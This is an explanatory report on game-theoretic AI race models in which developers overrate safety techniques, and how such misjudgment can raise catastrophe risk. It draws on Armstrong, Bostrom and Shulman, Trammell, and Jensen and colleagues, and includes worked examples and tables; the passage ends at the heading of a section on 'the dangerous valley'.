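# AI race models in which developers misjudge how safe their systems are

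## How a safety-versus-performance race model works, and where beliefs enter

A safety-versus-performance race model is a game-theoretic model of competition between developers of a dangerous technology. Each developer chooses how capable a system to build, or how boldly to deploy it. More capability or bolder deployment makes a developer more likely to beat the others, but also more likely to cause a catastrophe that harms everyone. Work of this kind on artificial intelligence goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, and much of it is about when competition pushes developers to cut corners. In most of these models, developers know how dangerous their systems are, whereas real developers have to estimate the danger and can get it badly wrong.

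Suppose two companies are racing, and a research group publishes a safety technique that halves the real danger of any system built with it. Both companies adopt the technique, but they misread the test results and conclude that it removes three quarters of the danger. Each can now justify to itself building a much more powerful system than it had planned, and each expects the other to reason the same way. If they keep to their old plans, the technique makes everyone safer. The gain disappears if they make their systems powerful enough to double the danger again. But they believe the danger would have to quadruple to cancel the gain, so they could easily end up with systems more dangerous than the ones they first planned.

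The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, presents a related puzzle in its *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*. A breakthrough makes many AI systems easy to align with human values, and every company learns about it, yet several years later the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as before. The model behind the app, which Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* credits to Robert Trager and four co-authors, allows for risk compensation, in which people take more risk because an activity has become, or seems to have become, safer. This can happen in GovAI's story without anyone being mistaken. No published race model seems to examine what happens when developers are mistaken about the breakthrough itself, so the numbers below come from a small illustrative model built from published parts. They illustrate the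 logic and are not forecasts.

### The rules of the race

Two developers choose a level of performance at the same time, x1 for the first and x2 for the second. Performance here covers both how capable the system is and how aggressively its developer deploys it. The first developer wins with probability

x1 / (x1 + x2)

so equal performance gives each an even chance, and a developer with twice its rival's performance wins two times in three. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, use the same contest rule.

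The winner then puts its system into the world. The chance that no catastrophe follows is

exp(−x/S)

where x is the winner's performance and S is true safety, a number that describes the technology and that neither developer controls. The economist Philip Trammell uses this function for a single developer in *Notes on risk compensation*. What matters in it is the ratio x/S. At a ratio of 0.1 the probability of catastrophe is about 10%, at 0.5 it is 39%, and at 1 it is 63%. A technique that doubles S halves the ratio at any given performance, and that is the precise meaning of "halves the real danger" in the case above. For small risks the probability itself then falls by nearly half as well. For large ones it falls by somewhat less: a developer that stays at a ratio of 0.5 while S doubles goes from 39% to 22%.

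The model assumes that only the winner's system can cause the catastrophe. A less restrictive model could let every developer's system pose its own risk, whether or not that developer wins. Restricting the risk to the winner keeps the arithmetic short and matches Armstrong and colleagues' setup.

The payoffs also follow Armstrong and colleagues. A developer that wins without a catastrophe gets 1, and a catastrophe gives everyone 0. A developer that loses to a rival whose system turns out safe gets 1 − e, where e is a number from 0 to 1 that they call enmity. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, explain that at e = 0.4, a firm regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. At e = 0 the firm doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers losing as bad as a catastrophe. Although e = 1 is extreme, it keeps the arithmetic simple, so the examples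 below use it unless otherwise stated.

### Nash equilibrium

Race models nearly always use a Nash equilibrium to predict what the developers do. This is a pair of choices where neither developer could do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose S = 1, e = 1 and the rival has chosen 0.5. A developer that chooses 0.25 wins one time in three and survives 78% of the time when it wins, so its expected payoff is 0.26. If it chooses 1, it wins two times in three but survives only 37% of those wins, so its expected payoff is 0.25. Matching the rival at 0.5 gives 0.30, the highest possible payoff. The rival is in the same position, so (0.5, 0.5) is an equilibrium, and the probability of catastrophe there is 39%.

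If both developers held back to 0.25, each would have an expected payoff of 0.39 instead of 0.30. But a developer whose rival is at 0.25 does better still by moving up to 0.39. The best response to 0.39 is 0.46, the best response to 0.46 is 0.49, and both developers climb back to 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues give this kind of step-by-step escalation as one reason to expect real teams to end up at the equilibrium.

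The general solution takes one line of reasoning. Start with both developers at the same performance x, and let one of them raise it by 1%. Its chance of winning goes up by a quarter of a percentage point, and winning in place of a safe rival is worth e. Against that, in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its chance of survival shrinks by x/S percent. The gain and the loss balance when

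x = eS/2

so the developers choose performance in proportion to safety. At that point x/S equals e/2 whatever S is. The risk of catastrophe is 39% at full enmity and 22% at e = 0.5, and a technique that raises S, if both developers judge it correctly, leaves the risk exactly where it was.

That last result is somewhat suspect because it depends on the exponential survival function, the contest rule, and useful performance having no upper limit. Modeling Cooperation make a similar point about an edge case of the model behind their app. It requires a particular form of contest and a safety improvement that carries over to every level of performance, and they think it is highly unlikely to apply in practice. Exact neutrality is best treated as a convenient baseline for measuring the effect of mistaken beliefs.

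The 39% arises even when no developer misjudges safety, because competition creates danger by itself. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some behavioural evidence for this. In its experiment, participants who lagged in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development. Any damage from misjudged safety adds to the danger from competition.

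### What the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* know

Armstrong and colleagues' own model differs slightly. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winning team's system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The maximum μ measures how much skill matters relative to recklessness. When μ is high, a team gains little ground by skimping on safety.

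The three of them solve the game under three assumptions about information.

- **No team knows any capability, its own included.** A team that shaves a sliver off its safety raises its chance of winning by that sliver divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s times e. The same sliver costs it something in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. Balancing the two gives s = μ/(en), or full safety if that exceeds 1.
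- **Each team knows only its own capability.** Weak teams now gamble and strong ones don't need to. A team with capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1.
- **Every team knows every capability.** The best team wins, and what counts is its lead Δ over the second. If the leader's safety is s, the second team can overtake only by dropping its own safety to just under s − Δ. It gains by doing so unless s is at most Δ/e, so Δ/e is as much safety as the leader can afford.

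The paper is best known for the result of comparing these cases. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, the formulas give a disaster risk of 50% when teams know no one's capability, not even their own, and 67% in the other two cases. At e = 0.5, the risk is zero when they know no one's capability, 56% when they know only their own, and 42% when they know everyone's. The risk is lowest in both examples when teams know nothing, and Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, where people would be better off not knowing.

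The teams in this model don't know who is ahead, but each knows its own s exactly, because it chooses s, and s is the probability that its system works. The model therefore doesn't support the conclusion that being vague about safety is also harmless. A team that doesn't know its rank can't tell whether it needs to cut corners, while a team that misjudged its safety would be wrong about the risk of cutting them, which could lead it to cut more or fewer. Armstrong and colleagues mention uncertainty about safety levels in a footnote, as one of several refinements they left out.

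### True safety and estimated safety

To include misjudgment in the model, let S remain the true safety of the technology, and let Ŝ be the value that a developer believes and acts on. Each developer first chooses its best performance as though survival had probability exp(−x/Ŝ). Survival then occurs with the actual probability, exp(−x/S).

Suppose the true S is 1 and both developers believe it is 2. Each chooses x = eŜ/2 = 1, twice what it would choose if it knew the truth. They think the risk of catastrophe is 39%, but the real risk depends on x/S, which is 1, so it is 63%. In this report, *equilibrium risk* always means the true probability of catastrophe, here 63%, once every developer has made its best choice given its own beliefs and its rivals' choices.

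To predict its rival, a developer needs some view of what the rival believes. The simplest assumption is that both hold the same Ŝ and both know it. Alternatively, they hold different estimates and know each other's, which is how Jensen and colleagues treat developers who disagree. This second assumption is strong, because a developer that learns that a competent rival puts the danger at twice its own figure simply takes the rival to be wrong. It uses the rival's estimate to predict the rival's behaviour but keeps its own estimate unchanged, although it might be expected to wonder whether the rival has noticed something. A third possibility is that developers can only guess at each other's estimates, so each has to choose a strategy against a range of possible rivals. In all of these cases, a rival's belief matters mainly because it helps predict the rival's performance. If a developer can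 directly see how hard its rival is pushing, and at full enmity cares only about its own wins, it doesn't need to know what the rival believes.

Developers can hold a false Ŝ in a Nash equilibrium, which requires only that no developer sees a better move given its beliefs, even if those beliefs about the technology are wrong. In the example, each developer expects the other to choose 1 and sees it do so, so neither is surprised by the other's choice. The only event in the model that could expose the error is the catastrophe, when it is too late for the developers to benefit from discovering it.

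Survival slightly reinforces the developers' misjudgment instead of correcting it. If the two developers come through, they have observed an outcome that had a 61% chance under their own estimate and a 37% chance under the true one, so the evidence favours their estimate by a factor of about 1.6. With smaller risks, a clean record carries very little information. A developer that runs a 2% chance of catastrophe with each release, but believes it is 1%, will get through ten releases unharmed 82% of the time. If its belief were correct, the figure would be 90%. Ten releases without a catastrophe therefore can't show which estimate is right, and they slightly favour the wrong one.

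This argument treats catastrophe as the only signal, but real systems also have near misses and small accidents. When these share a cause with the catastrophe, developers can count them and revise their safety estimates. A false estimate can still persist until a catastrophe happens if the dangerous failure has no minor version or appears only at a level of performance that nobody has tried yet.

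### What counts as a backfire

To judge whether the world is better off for having a technique, we compare equilibrium risk with the technique to equilibrium risk without it, with developers free to adjust in both cases. A technique *backfires* when this risk is higher with it. Comparing the true risk with the risk developers think they are running, or with the risk they would run if they knew the truth, measures the harm from misjudging safety, not the effect of having the technique.

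Traffic researchers have a scale for the same effect. Science Serving Society, a road safety site, describes a feedback number f for how road users react to a safety change. At f = 0, they don't react, and the change has the full benefit engineers expected. Between 0 and −1, their behaviour cancels part of the benefit, and at −1 it cancels all of it. Below −1, the change backfires and reduces safety.

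If both developers in the race model choose the same performance, a technique backfires when performance rises by a larger factor than true safety does. In the opening case true safety doubles, so the technique backfires if the companies more than double their performance.

Applying the test requires knowing what the developers would have believed without the technique, which differs between two kinds of error. Developers can misjudge the level of danger both before and after the technique, for instance by treating every system as half as dangerous as it is. Or they can judge the danger correctly at first and then overestimate how much the technique reduces it. The table shows both cases at full enmity.

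| Situation | True safety S | Estimated safety Ŝ | Performance each chooses | Risk they think they run | Equilibrium risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No technique, correct estimate | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 39% | 39% |
| Technique, correct estimate | 2 | 2 | 1 | 39% | 39% |
| Technique, too much credit for it | 2 | 4 | 2 | 39% | 63% |
| No technique, danger underrated throughout | 1 | 2 | 1 | 39% | 63% |
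| Technique, danger underrated throughout | 2 | 4 | 2 | 39% | 63% |

The opening case is the third row. The technique halves the danger as promised, yet it raises the risk of catastrophe from 39% to 63%. The last row has the same numbers in every column, and once the technique has arrived, the developers act and believe the same in both cases. But the technique did no harm in the last row, where the risk would have been 63% without it, so removing it would lower the risk only in the third row. Trammell makes the same distinction in his model of a single developer: a constant misjudgement of the danger doesn't change whether safety work helps or hurts, but a misjudgement of how much the work achieves can.

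A developer may make both errors, and they need not be in the same direction. Suppose two developers start out too fearful, estimating S at 0.5 when its true value is 1. They choose a performance of 0.25 and run a 22% risk. A new technique then doubles true safety to 2, but they believe it has quadrupled safety, so their estimate also rises to 2. Their estimate is now accurate, but they choose a performance of 1 and run a 39% risk, so the technique has increased the risk.

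## One developer who overrates a safety technique

A developer with no rivals still has to decide how far to push a dangerous technology, and it can push too far if it thinks a safety technique works better than it does. Studying this developer alone separates the harm caused by its mistake from the harm caused by competition.

Trammell built a simple model of this kind in *Notes on risk compensation*, a May 2024 forum post. People outside the developer do safety work first, and the developer then chooses its system's performance, knowing what they have achieved. The order matters because if the developer had already fixed its performance, any real improvement in safety would lower the risk, and even an overrated technique would do no harm until the next system.

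### How far the developer goes

The chance of survival is exp(−x/S), as in the race, but the developer has no rival to beat and wants performance for its own sake. Its payoff is x + k if everyone survives and 0 if there is a catastrophe. Trammell measures performance, x, by the benefit it brings, so each extra unit of x adds one unit to the payoff from survival. The constant k is the payoff from deploying nothing, which is how much the developer prefers life without the technology to a catastrophe.

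The developer's expected payoff is

exp(−x/S) · (x + k)

A small increase in x raises the second factor by a proportion of 1/(x + k) for each unit, and lowers the first by a proportion of 1/S. The two balance when x + k equals S, so the best choice is

x = S − k

or zero if S is smaller than k. Putting this back into the survival function gives a survival probability of

exp(−1 + k/S)

whenever the developer deploys anything. The effect of safety work then depends on the sign of k.

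- **k = 0.** The developer considers life without the technology as bad as the catastrophe. It raises performance in exact proportion to safety, and the risk of catastrophe stays at 63% however much safety improves.
- **k above zero.** The developer would rather have no technology than a catastrophe, which Trammell presumes is the more typical case. It deploys nothing until S exceeds k, and from then on more safety means more risk. With k = 5, doubling S from 10 to 20 triples performance from 5 to 15, and the risk goes from 39% to 53%.
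- **k below zero.** The developer considers life without the technology worse than the catastrophe. It already runs a large risk, and it raises performance less than proportionally when safety improves. With k = −5, doubling S from 10 to 20 takes performance from 15 to 25 and the risk from 78% down to 71%.

Aviation has a version of the middle case. Trammell notes that if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, no one would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Later improvements did make each flight much safer, which he attributes to the limited benefit of flying more recklessly. His basic model, by contrast, has no upper limit on useful performance.

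A negative k is implausible. A developer might think that the technology will avert other disasters, which makes life without it look worse. If those disasters are no worse than the catastrophe itself, this belief can lower k towards zero but not below it.

Trammell explains the result with a shopping analogy. When carrots get cheaper, a shopper who regards carrots and potatoes as near substitutes buys more carrots and fewer potatoes. The developer wants both capability and survival, and safety work reduces how much each unit of capability lowers the chance of survival. A developer with k above zero responds like the shopper, choosing more capability and accepting a lower chance of survival. If it overrates a safety technique, it chooses how much capability to build based on the risk it believes each unit adds, but the actual risk is higher.

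The size of these risks depends heavily on the survival function. In reply to a reader, Trammell tries 1 − x²/S, under which the first increases in performance add almost no risk. At k = 0 the risk is then one third instead of 63%, but it still doesn't change with S. He also says his results hold for S/(x + S), but this seems wrong. With that function, a developer whose S exceeds k gains from every increase in x, so it has no best choice of x unless something else limits performance.

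### Errors that magnify risk compensation and errors that lessen it

Trammell next supposes that the developer, which has so far known the true S, always believes it to be twice as large. The developer then chooses x = 2S − k, and the true survival probability is exp(−2 + k/S). It takes more risk than it would with correct beliefs. At k = 0, for example, the risk is 86% instead of 63%. But S still enters the formula only through k/S, so safety work raises or lowers the risk in the same cases as it would for a developer with correct beliefs.

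A footnote limits this result to cases where safety is high enough for the developer to deploy under both the true and the believed survival function. This excludes a wide range of cases. Suppose k = 5 and safety work raises S from 2.5 to 5. A developer that knows the true values deploys nothing anywhere in that range, so the work is harmless. A developer that always believes S is twice its true value thinks it rises from 5 to 10, and goes from not deploying to deploying at a performance of 5, which carries a 63% risk. The safety work therefore creates danger even though the developer's overconfidence stays the same.

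Outside that range, a mistake about how much safety has *improved* is the error that can change the sign of the effect. To show this, Trammell lets the developer believe that safety is S raised to a fixed power z. Suppose k = 0 and S rises from 1 to 2. At S = 1, the developer's estimate is correct for any z, and the risk is 63%.

- With z = 2, the estimate rises from 1 to 4, and the risk rises to 86%.
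- With z = 1, the estimate stays correct, and so does the risk of 63%.
- With z = ½, the estimate rises only to 1.41, and the risk falls to 51%.

The error increases risk compensation when the developer's estimate of safety grows by a larger factor than true safety, and reduces it when the estimate grows by a smaller factor. Trammell therefore advises people who want to raise the chance of survival to prefer, all else equal, work that lowers risk by more than it seems to. The extreme case would be improving safety in secret, though he notes that a developer usually has to know about a technique to use it.

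One reader of the post argued that people who build AI systems and people who work on AI safety differ much more in what they believe than in what they want. Trammell replied that he thought their preferences did differ, but that beliefs could well be the bigger reason for their disagreements. He added that, as with errors, the disagreements that matter most are about what additional safety work achieves.

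### How much overrating it takes

Trammell's post doesn't give a threshold at which an overrated technique starts to backfire, but one is easy to derive from his model. The numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose a developer is already deploying and judges safety correctly at S0. A new technique adds a to true safety and b to estimated safety. Since the developer sets performance at its estimate minus k, it raises performance by exactly b. The risk depends on the ratio x/S, which was 1 − k/S0 before the technique arrived. To keep that ratio the same, performance may rise by only 1 − k/S0 for each unit of real safety gained. The technique therefore backfires when

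b/a > 1 − k/S0

The table applies this to a developer that starts at S0 = 10 and receives a technique that really adds 5. The developer may fail to notice the improvement (b = 0), judge it correctly (b = 5) or overestimate it by a factor of two (b = 10).

| k | Risk without the technique | Unnoticed, b = 0 | Judged correctly, b = 5 | Overrated, b = 10 | Break-even b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 77.7% | 63.2% | 73.6% | 81.1% | 7.5 |
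| 0 | 63.2% | 48.7% | 63.2% | 73.6% | 5 |
| 5 | 39.3% | 28.3% | 48.7% | 63.2% | 2.5 |

The overestimate turns a helpful technique into a harmful one only in the top row. There, the technique lowers the risk from 77.7% to 73.6% if the developer judges it correctly, but raises it to 81.1% if the developer thinks it is twice as effective as it is. The developer can overrate the technique by up to half in this row before it raises the risk, but at k = 0 any overestimate raises it.

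At k = 5, the technique raises the risk even when the developer judges it correctly, and would do so even if the developer credited it with only 60% of its actual benefit. When the developer overrates the technique, the risk rises by about 24 percentage points, about 9 of which would have occurred with correct beliefs. If k is typically above zero, blaming the whole increase on overconfidence overstates its effect.

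The technique backfires most easily for the most cautious developer. That developer starts with a performance of 5 and a safety of 10, so the technique removes little danger, and a performance increase of only 2.5 cancels the benefit. The developer in the top row starts with a performance of 15, so the same technique removes much more danger, and performance has to rise by 7.5 to cancel the benefit.

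The condition also works for developers that were wrong from the start, provided that the right-hand side is their actual ratio x/S. A developer that always doubles the true safety figure also doubles the benefit of every technique, so b/a is 2. But its actual ratio was already 2 − k/S0, so the technique backfires exactly when k is above zero, as in Trammell's result. Long-standing overconfidence makes the starting risk higher, which leaves more risk for a new technique to remove.

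A safety measure can do harm even if nobody is mistaken about how well it works. *AI Safety* (2024) describes a rock climber who is certain to fall, so chalk on her hands only makes her fall from higher up. Delaying an AI system's failure would likewise do harm if the system were certain to fail and grew more dangerous the longer its failure was delayed. This argument assumes that failure is certain, whereas Trammell's developer can avoid the risk altogether by deploying nothing.

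### From no deployment to deployment

The effect of misplaced confidence is clearest when a developer starts out deploying nothing, because correct beliefs would have kept the risk at zero. Suppose k = 5 and true safety is 4. Safety is below k, so the developer deploys nothing and gets a payoff of 5. A technique then raises true safety to 4.5, which is still below k, so a developer that knew the true value would continue to deploy nothing.

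Now suppose the developer concludes from test results that safety has risen to 8. It chooses a performance of 3, believing that this carries a 31% risk and an expected payoff of 5.5, which beats 5. The risk is actually about 49%, and the expected payoff is 4.1. The developer is worse off by its own values, and everyone else faces a danger that they didn't face before.

The developer deploys nothing until its estimate passes 5, so a small overestimate of a weak technique may do no harm. Above 5, the risk rises gradually because the model lets the developer deploy in small steps. At an estimate of 5.1, the developer deploys a system with a performance of only 0.1, and the risk is about 2%. At an estimate of 6, the risk is 20%. If the only available system were a powerful one, the risk would jump from zero to a large value as soon as the developer's estimate was high enough to make that system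 seem worthwhile.

Estimates from economics suggest that the line between waiting and deploying can fall well within the range of reasonable disagreement. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how long a society should use an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a constant yearly chance of ending the world. One version of his model is the same as Trammell's, written in different notation. In that version, Jones assumes that the benefit grows with the logarithm of consumption and that a year of life today is worth six times a person's annual consumption. This corresponds to k = 6, and S is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

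If the yearly danger is 1%, S is 10 and the society should use the AI for 40 years. Over that time, consumption rises 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is about 33%. If the yearly danger is 2%, S is 5, which is below k, and the society shouldn't use the AI at all. Jones says both danger figures are made up, but that our uncertainty about the real figure surely includes both.

Jones assumes that the society knows the true danger. If the danger is 2% a year but the society believes it is 1%, perhaps because it has overrated a safety technique, it uses the AI for 40 years and runs a 55% risk of extinction, when the right choice was to run no risk. The error does much less damage in a more risk-averse society that Jones also considers, for which the benefit of consumption has a ceiling. With a danger of 1% a year, that society uses the AI for only 4.5 years and accepts a 4% risk. If it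 made the same mistake, its true risk would be about 9%.

### What correct beliefs protect

Trammell's developer can rationally respond to a safety technique by running a higher risk of catastrophe, even when it understands the technique perfectly. When the technique improves true safety, the developer could keep its old performance and have a better chance of survival, which would raise its expected payoff. If its beliefs are correct and it chooses higher performance instead, its expected payoff must be higher still. A better technique therefore never makes a lone developer with correct beliefs worse off by its own values.

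Hoy and Polborn (2014), in *The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities*, prove a more general version. In their model, each player chooses a level of precaution, and a player's payoff can also depend on how careful the others are. If one player's care doesn't affect the others, better safety technology always raises everyone's payoff, even though players may take less care. This isn't guaranteed when players' choices affect each other.

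None of this prevents the probability of survival from falling, because the developer is trading survival off against performance. In the bottom row of the table, where k = 5, the technique raises the expected payoff of a developer with correct beliefs from 6.1 to 7.7 but lowers the chance of survival from 61% to 51%. The developer is better off by its own values, but someone who shares the danger and gets nothing from higher performance is worse off.

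If the developer has false beliefs about safety, the technique can leave it worse off, although this often takes a large error. In the overrated case, the probability of survival falls to 37%, but the developer's expected payoff is 7.4, compared with 6.1 without the technique. True safety is 15 in this example, and the developer would have to believe it was nearly 28 to end up worse off than without the technique.

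Small errors barely reduce the developer's expected payoff. If it overestimates safety by 10%, putting it at 16.5 instead of 15, its expected payoff falls by about half a percent, while the chance of survival falls by about 5 percentage points. The payoff changes so little because, near the best choice, the gain from slightly more performance almost exactly offsets the loss from slightly more risk. A developer that cares only about its own payoff therefore has little reason to seek a more accurate estimate, even when that estimate would noticeably change everyone's chance of survival.

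## Two competing developers who share the same overestimate

A lone developer that overrates a safety technique at least keeps what it gains from building a more capable system. In a race, the developer may lose that gain, because a rival that draws the same wrong conclusion from the same test results also builds a more capable system. Both then run more risk without becoming more likely to win.

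### Adding a price for performance

The race follows the same rules as before, except that each developer now pays c for every unit of performance, whether or not it wins. Jensen and colleagues model the cost of computing power in much the same way. From here on, λ replaces 1 − e as the value of losing to a rival whose system turns out safe. Both developers have the same estimate of safety, Ŝ. The numbers are again illustrative.

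The first developer thinks its expected payoff is

p · exp(−x1/Ŝ) + (1 − p) · λ · exp(−x2/Ŝ) − c · x1

where p is its chance of winning, x1/(x1 + x2). As before, both developers raise performance until the gain from a better chance of winning no longer outweighs the loss from a lower chance of survival, except that the gain now has to cover c as well:

exp(−x/Ŝ) · [(1 − λ)/(4x) − 1/(2Ŝ)] = c

The first term in the bracket is the gain and the second is the loss. If performance is free, c is 0 and the formula reduces to the earlier result,

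x = Ŝ(1 − λ)/2

The true chance of survival is then exp(−(1 − λ)Ŝ/(2S)), so a technique that the developers judge correctly still does not change the risk. If they were right before and overrate the technique at all, it raises the risk. At λ = 0.5, the risk starts at 22.1%. An overestimate of 10% raises it to 24.0%, and an overestimate by a factor of two to 39.3%.

### How much error the developers can afford

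The assumption that performance is free is unrealistic, and it matters a lot. The table uses λ = 0.5, c = 0.1, and a technique that doubles true safety from 1 to 2.

| Situation | S | Ŝ | Performance each chooses | Risk they think they run | Equilibrium risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No technique, correct estimate | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Technique, unnoticed | 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 18.2% | 9.6% |
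| Technique, correct estimate | 2 | 2 | 0.34 | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| Technique, break-even estimate | 2 | 2.57 | 0.40 | 14.5% | 18.2% |
| Technique, overrated by a factor of two | 2 | 4 | 0.52 | 12.3% | 23.0% |
| Technique, total confidence | 2 | no limit | 1.25 | 0% | 46.5% |

When both developers judge its safety correctly, the technique now lowers the risk, but only by 2.6 percentage points. They can overestimate safety by about 29% before the technique does more harm than good. If both believe that nothing can go wrong, the risk is 46.5%.

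There is room for error because both danger and cost discourage each developer from raising performance, and the technique reduces only the danger. Without the technique, cost accounts for about a fifth of the restraint. When the estimate of safety doubles, an extra unit of performance seems half as dangerous but still costs 0.1, so the developers raise performance by only 69%. Doubling performance would cancel the technique's benefit, and the developers would do that if they overestimated safety by 29%.

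Some of the damage comes from each developer's own belief about safety and some from its expectations about its rival. With correct beliefs, both developers would choose a level of 0.34. A developer that believes safety is 4 but expects its rival to stay at 0.34 would go up to 0.46. Because the rival makes the same calculation, each then has a reason to go higher, and they settle at 0.52.

It also takes a smaller overestimate to hurt the developers themselves than to hurt a lone developer. Each has an expected payoff of 0.593 without the technique and only 0.599 with it if they judge it correctly. If they overrate it by a factor of two, their true expected payoff is 0.525. An overestimate of just 6% leaves both worse off than they would be without the technique. The lone developer could tolerate a much larger error because it valued the extra performance for its own sake. Here the extra performance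 cancels out, since each developer still wins half the time.

These figures assume that the developers judged the danger correctly before the technique arrived. If they had always believed safety was twice its true value, the technique would have lowered the risk from 28.8% to 23.0%.

### What moves the break-even point

The break-even overestimate depends most on the cost of performance, c. With λ still at 0.5, it is 13% at c = 0.05 and 70% at c = 0.2. At c = 0.4, the developers would have to put safety at nearly four times its true value before the technique backfired. Above about c = 0.57, no overestimate is large enough to make it backfire. Cost limits even developers who think their systems can't fail to a performance of (1 − λ)/(4c), which in this range is less than double what they would have chosen without the technique.

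A flat price per unit of performance probably understates how much cost restrains developers. In one scenario that Jensen and colleagues plot, performance grows with the square root of computing power, so doubling performance takes four times as much computing power. Suppose each developer pays a total of 0.25x² for performance x. The risk is then 18.2% without the technique and 13.8% with it if the developers judge its safety correctly. If they overrate safety by a factor of two, the risk is 17.2%, still lower than without the technique. They would have to overrate safety by a factor of about 2.6 to reach the break-even point, and total confidence would give a risk of 22%.

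The brake weakens if the technique also makes performance easier to achieve, which is plausible for techniques that make AI systems do what their developers intend. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) point out in *Safeguarding the safeguards* that the same methods often make a system both safer and more useful. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and made the language model GPT-4 more useful to customers. In the race, if a technique doubles safety and also halves c, developers with correct beliefs double their performance and the risk stays at 18.2%. Any overestimate of safety then raises the risk above that level.

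The gap between winning and losing, 1 − λ, matters much less than one might expect, at least when only the winner's system is dangerous. The next table gives the break-even overestimate at c = 0.1 for three values of λ. In the last column, either developer's system can cause a catastrophe, whether or not it wins, so the chance of survival is exp(−(x1 + x2)/S).

| Value of losing, λ | Gap, 1 − λ | Break-even if only the winner is dangerous | Break-even if every developer is dangerous |
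|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 27% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 29% | 19% |
| 0 | 1 | 32% | 36% |

In the third column, a wider gap makes developers push harder with or without the technique, so the gap has little effect on the comparison. But the risk and its increase are both larger at a wider gap. When the developers overrate the technique by a factor of two, the risk goes from 9.7% to 12.6% at a gap of 0.25, and from 32.0% to 39.0% at a gap of 1.

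*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft about races between states, also finds that safety improvements are more likely to reduce risk when rivals are more hostile. In its model, improvements can raise risk at first but always lower it once the technology is safe enough, and that point comes sooner when rivals are more hostile. The mechanism is different because states choose between more and less capable versions of a technology, and a less hostile state needs a larger gain in safety before it will switch to the more capable, riskier version.

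When every system is dangerous, the world is less safe even though each developer is more careful. At λ = 0.5, performance without the technique falls from 0.20 to 0.14, but the risk rises from 18.2% to 24.7% because there are now two sources of it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reports a similar result for a race between AI companies whose speed endangers them all. Adding companies can lead each one to put a smaller share of its computing power into research, yet the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

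The effect on the room for error depends on λ, the value a developer places on a safe loss. At λ = 0.5 or 0.75, a developer still has something to protect when it loses, and its own system now threatens that too. Danger therefore accounts for more of its restraint and the bill for less, so it responds more strongly to a false belief that the danger has shrunk, and the room for error shrinks. At λ = 0, it has nothing to protect once it has lost. Its rival's system makes the prize less likely to survive, so the bill accounts for more of its restraint and the room for error grows slightly.

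The race model also leaves out what Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* calls crowding out, where safety work by outsiders leads a developer to do less of its own. In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers divide computing power between safety and performance, and one that thinks safety is easy to achieve also thinks it needs less computing power for it. If developers could cut their safety work as well as raise performance, an overrated technique could do harm in both ways, and the break-even overestimate would probably be smaller.

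### Other survival functions

The function exp(−x/S) is convenient, but nobody knows how danger grows with performance. Trammell's results carry over to other functions as long as the safety improvement works like a change of scale, meaning that a developer can multiply its performance by some fixed factor, whatever its starting level, and keep the same chance of survival. In a race where performance is free, all such functions give the same baseline, in which a correctly judged technique leaves the chance of survival unchanged and any overestimate lowers it.

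Once performance costs something, the size of the margin depends on the function. The table keeps λ = 0.5 and c = 0.1 and doubles S from 1 to 2 under three functions that meet the condition. The third is the form Jensen and colleagues' survival function takes if safety spending is fixed and doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding disaster.

| Chance of survival | Risk without technique | Judged correctly | Overrated by a factor of two | Break-even overestimate |
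|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − x²/S | 8.5% | 7.6% | 13.1% | 14% |
| exp(−x/S) | 18.2% | 15.6% | 23.0% | 29% |
| S/(x + S) | 19.1% | 16.0% | 21.8% | 46% |

The pattern holds in all three, but the 29% break-even figure is not an estimate of any real-world quantity.

Functions that break the condition can change the pattern. A reader of Trammell's post objected that some useful AI systems pose no threat of existential catastrophe, whereas under exp(−x/S) any performance above zero carries some risk. Trammell replied that one can set zero at the most capable harmless system and measure performance from there. That works for a lone developer but not in this race, because the chance of winning depends on the ratio of the two developers' performances, and moving the zero changes the ratio.

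Suppose the first 0.1 of performance is harmless and only the excess adds risk. Without the technique, the risk is 9.9%. With it, the risk is 11.5% if the developers' beliefs are correct and 19.3% if they overrate the technique by a factor of two. The technique now raises the risk even when nobody is mistaken. For the risk to stay at 9.9%, the developers would have to *underrate* the technique, putting safety at about 1.7 instead of 2. As with the most cautious lone developer, the technique removes little risk at the old performance, so a modest increase in performance cancels the reduction.

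The condition can also fail in the other direction. Suppose every system carries some danger unrelated to performance, so that the probability of survival is exp(−a − x/S), and a technique lowers a from 0.4 to 0.2 while S stays at 1. The risk falls from 44.2% to 32.5% if the developers judge the technique correctly, and to 33.0% if they believe it has removed this danger completely. This large overestimate does almost no harm because a belief about a has no bearing on how much danger an extra unit of performance adds. It affects the developers' choices only by making the prize seem slightly more likely to survive, and so slightly more worth pursuing.

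It therefore matters which systems the developers think the extra safety applies to. This fits Trammell's advice on choosing safety work. Other things being equal, he would prefer work that makes a medium-capability system much safer if the developer was going to deploy it anyway, but does not do the same for a more capable system that the developer was holding back out of fear. Developers would lose the benefit of that choice if they wrongly believed that the work also made the more capable system much safer.

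### The dangerous valley

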